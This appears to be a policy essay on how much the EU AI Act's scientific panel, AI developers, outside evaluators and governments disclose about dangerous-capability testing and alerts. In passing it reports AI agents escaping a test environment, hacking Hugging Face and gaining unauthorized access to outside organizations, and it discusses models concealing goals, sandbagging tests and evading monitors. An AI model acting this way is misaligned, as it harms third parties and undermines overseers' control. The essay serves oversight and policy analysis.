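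After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also classify the model as posing systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But alerts are advisory, and the AI Office decides whether to take any of these steps.

### Appointment and interests

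*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) contains the detailed rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* that the final version differed significantly from an earlier draft on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency.

The Commission chooses the members through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country in that group may have more than three. Members may not work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest, their own or a close family member's, that someone could reasonably think compromises them. The panel's secretariat must publish members' names, CVs and declarations.

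This is more than outsiders knew about SAGE's participants in early 2020, but the ban on contracts covers only those held by the members themselves. An expert might work for an institute that a developer pays under contract to test its models. The regulation does not mention employers' contracts, so the public would learn of this contract only if the expert thought it worth declaring.

The Commission also has a good deal of control over the panel's work. It appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and assigns members to tasks. The AI Office and the Commission's research service jointly provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The American biosecurity board depended on NIH in a similar way, which is why Michael Osterholm complained about its agenda. The EU panel has one protection that the American board seems to have lacked. Its members can start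 preparing an alert whenever they like, so the AI Office cannot prevent one by leaving a subject off the agenda. However, the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so this work would be unpaid.

### From a member's concern to a vote

Suppose a virologist on the panel suspects that a newly released model gives amateurs substantial help in growing a dangerous virus. The table shows who would see the evidence, reasoning, vote and outcome if she pursued an alert, and what the rules require the panel or the AI Office to publish.

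| Stage | Who sees it | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the virologist finds in public sources | Anyone | Permitted |
| The developer's confidential documents | The AI Office and up to three panel members | Forbidden |
| A hearing with outsiders, if the panel holds one | The participants | Required for the conclusions and the list of participants |
| Discussion, dissent and vote | Panel members and, in practice, the secretariat | No rule |
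| The alert and its reasons | The panel and the AI Office | Arguably required, except for protected information |
| A decision to act on the alert | The AI Office, member states' representatives and the panel members who advise on the response | No rule |
| A decision to close the alert | The AI Office and probably the panel | No rule |

A panel member's duty of secrecy covers "information of a confidential nature" that she acquires through the panel or through other activities under the regulation. If her suspicion came from a published paper, she could discuss it with anyone. The regulation does not define "information of a confidential nature", but the Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rule. Article 78 of the AI Act also binds everyone involved in applying the law to confidentiality. It protects trade secrets and source code, official investigations, and public and national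 security, among other things.

She could ask for a hearing with outside experts and companies. If at least three members want one, the chair may ask the secretariat to organize it, and the Commission must then publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. This is the most open part of the procedure, so it may not suit her purpose. Announcing a hearing on whether a named model can help people grow viruses would draw attention to the model before anyone had established that the danger was real.

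To go further, the virologist might need the developer's own test results. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain them, but only the member in charge of the task (the "rapporteur") and two contributors may read them, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to the data's security. She would see the documents only if officials had appointed her to one of the three roles.

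An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. If the case for the alert rests on developer documents that only three members have read, at least 28 of those votes must come from members who have not read them. The regulation does not specify how much the three readers may tell their colleagues. Abstaining for lack of evidence has the same effect on the result as voting no.

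Limiting the number of readers makes a leak less likely. At the invented risk of 0.5% per reader used in the bird flu example, the chance of at least one leak is 1.5% with three readers and 26% with 60. But the panel's judgment may then depend on very few people. If each of three readers interprets the documents correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the rest of the panel follows their majority, the panel will be right 78.4% of the time. If all 60 members could judge the evidence that well and independently, their majority would almost always be right. When the other 57 simply follow the three readers, the AI Office learns no more from a vote of 60 to nothing than from a vote among the three. The best remedy would be a detailed written account of the evidence that all 60 members could read, with the most dangerous specifics removed.

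The regulation has no rule on whether the panel's meetings are open, and it does not require minutes. By contrast, American law makes advisory committee meetings open by default and lists the permitted reasons for closing them. The EU regulation also does not mention minority views, so a member who thought an alert exaggerated the danger would have no right to attach her reasons to it.

The regulation also doesn't specify whether members vote in turn or, as FDA committees do, simultaneously, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the count. It does require the panel's own rules to cover voting, "including through silence procedure", under which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This is convenient when 60 busy people in different countries need to approve routine documents, but it would be a poor way to approve an alert, because silence from a member who hasn't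 read the proposal counts as agreement. The requirement for a majority of members may rule it out for alerts, though the regulation does not settle this explicitly.

The panel could fill many of these gaps through its rules of procedure, which the secretariat must publish. For instance, it could promise to report vote counts and summarize dissent without naming anyone, as the biosecurity board did in 2012. But because the secretariat must agree to the rules, the panel cannot become more open than the Commission wants.

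### From the alert to the AI Office's response

The panel must give its reasons for the alert, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the company. It sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface, which it can also use to correct or withdraw the alert.

It is unclear whether the public has a right to see the alert. Article 12 of the regulation requires the secretariat to publish, "without undue delay", the opinions and recommendations that the panel gives in carrying out its tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act. Alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, which suggests that an alert is an opinion the secretariat must publish. But the regulation mentions alerts by name in several other places and not in its list of things to publish. A secure interface may also seem unnecessary if the alert will be published online soon afterwards.

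The case for publication seems stronger. The interface would be useful even if alerts were published, because it protects the supporting evidence and gives the AI Office time to act first. But officials could defend either reading, and the panel has not published an alert that would show which one they prefer.

Article 12, if it applies, has exceptions for confidential business information, trade secrets and the "strategic interests of the Union". None of these clearly covers hazardous information, such as a description of the questions that led a model to give dangerous answers. Article 78 of the Act probably does, since it protects public security, and this gives the EU a firmer basis for withholding such a description than American officials have for closing a meeting about one. The regulation does not make clear whether the secretariat must publish the rest of an alert when one passage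 is too sensitive.

The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it thinks something is missing, it can ask for more information, and the two weeks do not start until that information arrives. It then decides whether to use its powers against the developer or close the alert.

If the AI Office acts on an alert, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the secretariat must appoint three panel members to advise on the response. The developer will find out by the time it receives a demand for documents. The regulation does not require the Office to tell the public that an alert led to its action.

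If the AI Office closes the alert, even fewer people have to be told. The regulation requires the Office to give the panel reasons for refusing to request documents from a developer, but not for closing an alert. The Office also has to inform the AI Board only when it plans to act. An outsider who heard about the alert could request it under the EU's general law on access to documents, but that law allows officials to refuse in order to protect commercial interests or investigations.

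The Office could therefore reject a warning backed by a majority of the EU's chosen experts without anyone outside the panel and the Commission finding out. When the FDA approved aducanumab, anyone could compare the decision with the committee's vote, and the resignations that followed needed little explanation. The virologist could resign too, but she might have to keep her reasons secret. The regulation also leaves open whether the existence of a closed alert is confidential, and a cautious member would probably assume that it is.

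### The panel's first six months

The European Commission appointed all 60 members of the panel on June 1, 2026, two months before the AI Office gained its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members, together with a separate Advisory Forum that includes industry and civil society. Most members work at universities. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

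The panel's first major subject was two incidents from that summer. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Office then sent them formal requests for information. On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, addressed a special panel meeting on the incidents and on whether models are becoming harder to monitor.

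The panel met again on November 23, in person for the first time. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the company had changed in response. Members also began planning work on biological, chemical and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The public can therefore learn which subjects the panel discussed and roughly what it wanted to ask, but not what any member thought or whether members disagreed.

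The European Commission's accounts of the panel up to late November mention no opinion or alert. This is weak evidence that the panel has issued no alert, because the AI Office would have to disclose little about one. The accounts do show that the Office can question developers, with the panel's help, without publicly relying on an alert. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on November 5, has the members' biographies and declarations of interest but no rules of procedure.

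Amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes delays to the rules for high-risk systems, lighter requirements for some businesses and further banned practices. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendments also clarify and expand the supervisory powers of the AI Office, which receives the panel's advice. In November the Commission still described the panel as operating under Article 68 and the 2025 regulation, so the amendments have not replaced the panel's legal basis.

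### Criticism and replies

Critics in the autumn of 2026 were more worried about weak enforcement than about secrecy. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his remarks and a *New York Times* finding that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and in October she pointed to the information requests as proof that it had started.

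An office that small has good reason to want 60 outside specialists. It may also struggle to investigate a complicated alert properly in two weeks. If it closed an alert, the public could not tell whether it did so because the evidence was poor or because it lacked the staff to check.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. They argue that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations, including safety test results. Members of the scientific panel could do some of this checking. But if only three of them may read the documents and none may discuss them, outsiders would have to trust the panel instead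 of the developer. That would still be an improvement, because the panel's members have declared their interests and do not profit from selling the model.

A legal objection could also limit what the panel can achieve. Constantin writes that lawyers told reporters the Act exempts research and so does not cover models that a company is still testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the summer's incidents as a test of that question. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might have to close a scientifically sound alert because the model was not yet on the market. The Office therefore has a strong reason to publish its grounds for closing alerts, since legislators could fix a legal gap if they knew about it.

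Developers have a legitimate interest in secrecy too. An alert requires only a reason for suspicion, so a company could lose customers over a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. Developers would also have more reason to write evasive documents if they expected the panel to publish what they handed over. These are good reasons to protect the documents and to delay releasing an alert until the AI Office has responded. They do not justify letting the Office keep secret how many alerts it has received and closed in a year, since those totals would reveal nothing about any particular company.

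### International panels that write for the public

Two international bodies cover much of the same science as the EU panel but publish their conclusions. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025 with 40 members from all regions. It devoted its first short report to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the report on September 21, about two months after the breach. The panel released the report before editing was complete, in time for a meeting of world leaders. The panel found that companies had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and it raised the "more insidious" concern that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

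The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, summarizes published research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It is written for policymakers and the public, and does not recommend particular policies.

Both bodies can publish freely because they rely mostly on evidence that is already public. Other scientists can check their sources and object, and an error does not endanger a confidential investigation. But they depend on what companies have chosen to disclose, and neither can trigger enforcement against a developer.

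Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, works under both kinds of rules. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is one of the EU panel's 60 members. In September he said publicly that the Hugging Face incident raised "serious questions" about how companies train AI agents. But if he reads OpenAI's confidential answers to the Commission as an EU panel member, he must not disclose them.

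## What AI developers and testers publish about dangerous capabilities

The confidential documents that members of the EU panel may read come from AI developers, which run most of the tests of their own models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can substantially help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Outsiders would need to see how a company ran the test to check its claim that its model is safe, but some of those details could also help an attacker.

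### The parts of an evaluation

OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test its GPT-5 model before releasing it in 2025. According to OpenAI, the subjects included "wet lab planning feasibility", meaning how well the model could plan practical laboratory work. In a biology evaluation of this kind, specialists first write test items, which are questions or tasks with a key for marking the answers. The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, for example by rewording questions, giving it software tools or using a version without the training that makes it refuse. They mark the transcript of each attempt to produce a score. Finally, someone judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, the level of ability at which the company has said it will take stronger precautions.

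A model's score on a capability test can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. A model that completes a task in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A company that allows one attempt per task could therefore report a low score for a model that would be very useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognize a good answer.

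Chance also affects whether a model scores below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model answers 28 of 50 questions correctly, or 56%. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. Readers told only that the model scored below the threshold cannot see how uncertain that result is. Publishing the number of questions would let them see this without revealing anything that helps someone grow a virus.

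| Part of a biology evaluation | Danger if published | What an outsider could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and marking key | Often high, because they can gather scattered expert knowledge in one place | Whether the test measures the skill that matters, and whether the marking was right |
| Methods of drawing out ability | High if they defeat the model's safeguards, otherwise low | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
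| Transcripts | High for successful attempts, lower for most failures | Whether the model could not answer, refused, or did badly on purpose |
| Overall score, with the number of items and attempts | Low | Whether the result is clearly below the threshold |
| Threshold and verdict | Very low | Whether the company followed its own rule |

The parts of an evaluation that would teach outsiders the most are also the most dangerous to publish. Even scores can be risky if a company breaks them down too finely. A chart showing that a model is most helpful with one stage of making a pathogen would create an attention hazard, because attackers could learn from it when to use the model. An overall score and a general description of the skills tested are much less risky to publish.

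### Danger and other reasons for secrecy

Apart from the risk of helping attackers, publishing test questions can make the tests less reliable. Later models may learn the answers in training, and their scores would then no longer measure ability. A developer could even train a model to fail the questions. These are good reasons to keep most questions private, but not to withhold the scores or the number of attempts. Testers can also publish a few harmless questions that they no longer use.

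Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets and to avoid embarrassment, though they are unlikely to admit the second reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publicly share information that "could be useful to malicious actors" or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

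Three weeks later, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could argue that this is also a safety concern, since those developers might be careless. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose mattered more.

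METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what it showed overall. Another expert reading the same evidence might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

An earlier Anthropic document shows how a public summary can mislead without being false. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have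 been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement only because an outside organization had read the private report and was free to discuss its conclusions.

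### Terms for outside evaluators

METR's access to Anthropic has grown over about a year. For a review in October 2025, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). That review was published even though METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model was too small and its questions too coarse.

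In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They work in its offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether the findings depend heavily on the missing material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. One of them, SecureBio, specializes in biological risks, so the evaluator best placed to check a conclusion about those risks may be less free than METR to discuss it.

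OpenAI's terms are narrower. On November 16, 2026, it announced agreements with four research organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had said it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

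Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. He thought the program might satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, but not Altman's promise.

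A narrow scope can hide more than redaction does, because readers can see that something has been redacted, but an assessor who never sees a document cannot report that it would have changed the verdict. One remedy is for assessors to publish their terms before they start. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what its staff will examine over six weeks, the conditions they will work under and what they expect to publish. Readers will then know to ask about any promised finding that never appears.

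Disclosure also depends on whether information is published or withheld by default. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved the non-public information that could appear in the public report. Under that arrangement, a company can keep a fact secret by doing nothing. If a company has to request each redaction instead, it must at least decide that the fact is worth hiding, and the evaluator can count the requests.

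### Government testers

Government institutes can test a model without being paid by its developer, but most of them still depend on companies for early access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published useful results while withholding dangerous details. In May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it reported that several models had answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It kept the questions private and did not name the five models it tested. Readers could learn what the technology was capable of in general, but they could not use the results to check any one company's claims.

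Even a list of the models AISI has tested would help, and publishing it would do no harm. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. On December 3 a British minister told Parliament that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister mentioned AISI's strong relationship with Anthropic but did not say which models AISI had tested or missed.

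The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to it for security testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed and critical comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones. DeepSeek's models were free to download, so CAISI did not need the company's cooperation. Testers have more reason to be discreet when a company can refuse to send them its next model.

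### Redaction under state law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe and justify each redaction in the published document, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

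SB 53's redaction rule is better than the EU's rule for its panel's alerts because it requires a company to say which kind of secret it is keeping. But it treats protecting trade secrets and protecting the public as equally good reasons for redaction, and nobody routinely compares the full text with the published version. It also applies only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so it doesn't cover redactions that a company requires in an outside evaluator's report.

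New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It let developers redact the public copy of their safety plan on similar grounds, but the state's attorney general and homeland security officials could ask for a copy redacted only where federal law required it. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

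### The unpublished American framework

The federal government's testing system is more secretive than either state law. President Trump created it on June 2, 2026, when he signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also provides for classified tests run by the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

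The system soon looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved.

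The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In an October article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed some basic facts that outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. In early November, the news site The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

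The administration has good reasons to keep some of this information secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A test of whether a model can break into important computer systems could reveal weaknesses in those systems, and a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them.

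Those arguments justify classifying the tests, but not the rules for using them. Kant's test would also allow only the details to stay secret. The government could publish which models it reviews, how long a review may take, who decides and how a company can appeal, without revealing the test questions. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass the usual rulemaking and accountability. If a company does not know the rules, it cannot easily show that officials broke them, and the public cannot tell whether a model was delayed because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favor.

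### Testing the compromises

Most proposals for partial disclosure try to prevent both leaks that help attackers and wrong verdicts that no outsider can detect. In June 2025 METR suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. It also warned that disclosure rules could discourage developers from looking for risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. A company that must publish every alarming result can avoid having any by testing less, so disclosure rules work best alongside rules on which tests to run.

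Publishing only the verdict and restricting the evidence is the safest choice against leaks, but it does almost nothing to expose errors. Outsiders can see that a company followed its own rule if its score was right, but they can't check the score. Also publishing the threshold, the overall score and the numbers of questions and attempts would reveal some weak verdicts at little risk, though it would not show whether the test measured the wrong skill.

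Cleared outside reviewers with full access can find mistakes that no summary would show, but each of them could leak. The bird flu example used an invented leak risk of 0.5% per reader, which gives a team of six a 3.0% chance of at least one leak. Suppose each team has a 70% chance of noticing a wrong verdict. Adding a second, independent team of six would raise the chance of a leak to 5.8%, but cut the chance of missing the error from 30% to 9%. That seems worthwhile for information about training costs, but it might not be for a working method of making a pathogen, where a single leak could be catastrophic. The benefit would be smaller if both teams relied on documents that the company had selected.

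Reviewers can lower the risk of a leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models animal codenames, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see a model's answers. New staff practice responding to awkward questions. Even so, METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. Reviewers can also work on the developer's own equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, which leaves fewer copies to steal.

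Secrecy also restricts what reviewers can say. Under METR's policy, staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official statements they should not say that no company is close to a particular capability. The policy sensibly guards against accidental leaks, but it leaves a reviewer who disagrees with METR's published verdict little room to say so. A promise to print minority opinions, as the US biosecurity board did on the bird flu papers, would help.

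In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes a more basic objection to relying on private review. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good scores may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. Trusted reviewers can check a calculation in private, but when experts disagree about what the evidence means, they need to debate it with people outside the review. This objection is weaker for biology tests, where specialists can more easily agree on whether an answer is correct.

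Legislators are another possible group of cleared readers. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on its research. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the missing information was commercially sensitive, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that the reasons for not publishing the material did not rule out showing it to a committee in private. He is right, because Anthropic's stated worry is that competitors will learn its methods. The committee would still need technical advisers to understand the evidence, and a politician who found a problem might be unable to explain it to voters.

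Delaying publication works well for secrets that lose their value over time. In October 2026, a METR employee and another researcher reported new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. A company can fix such flaws before anyone publishes the details. Training methods also become less valuable as competitors catch up, so a company could promise that after, say, two years it would release evidence withheld for commercial reasons. That would be too late to stop the release of a dangerous model, but outsiders could find out which evaluators had been right. Delay offers little protection against information that stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

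Publishing a reason for each redaction takes little effort and helps outsiders see what kind of secret a company is protecting. But the reason can itself reveal confidential information, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. METR similarly warns in its confidentiality policy that telling someone you don't have access to a model can reveal who does. A broad label such as "training method" or "biological detail" would usually be vague enough to avoid this problem.

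However, a company can give the same reason for any redaction, so these reasons do little to help readers spot a wrong verdict unless someone who has read the full text checks them. For example, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

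METR has also listed what it redacted from its GPT-5 report. Sato, a METR staff member, said the report left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". Governments that rely on such reports to decide whether a model is safe to release should want stricter terms.
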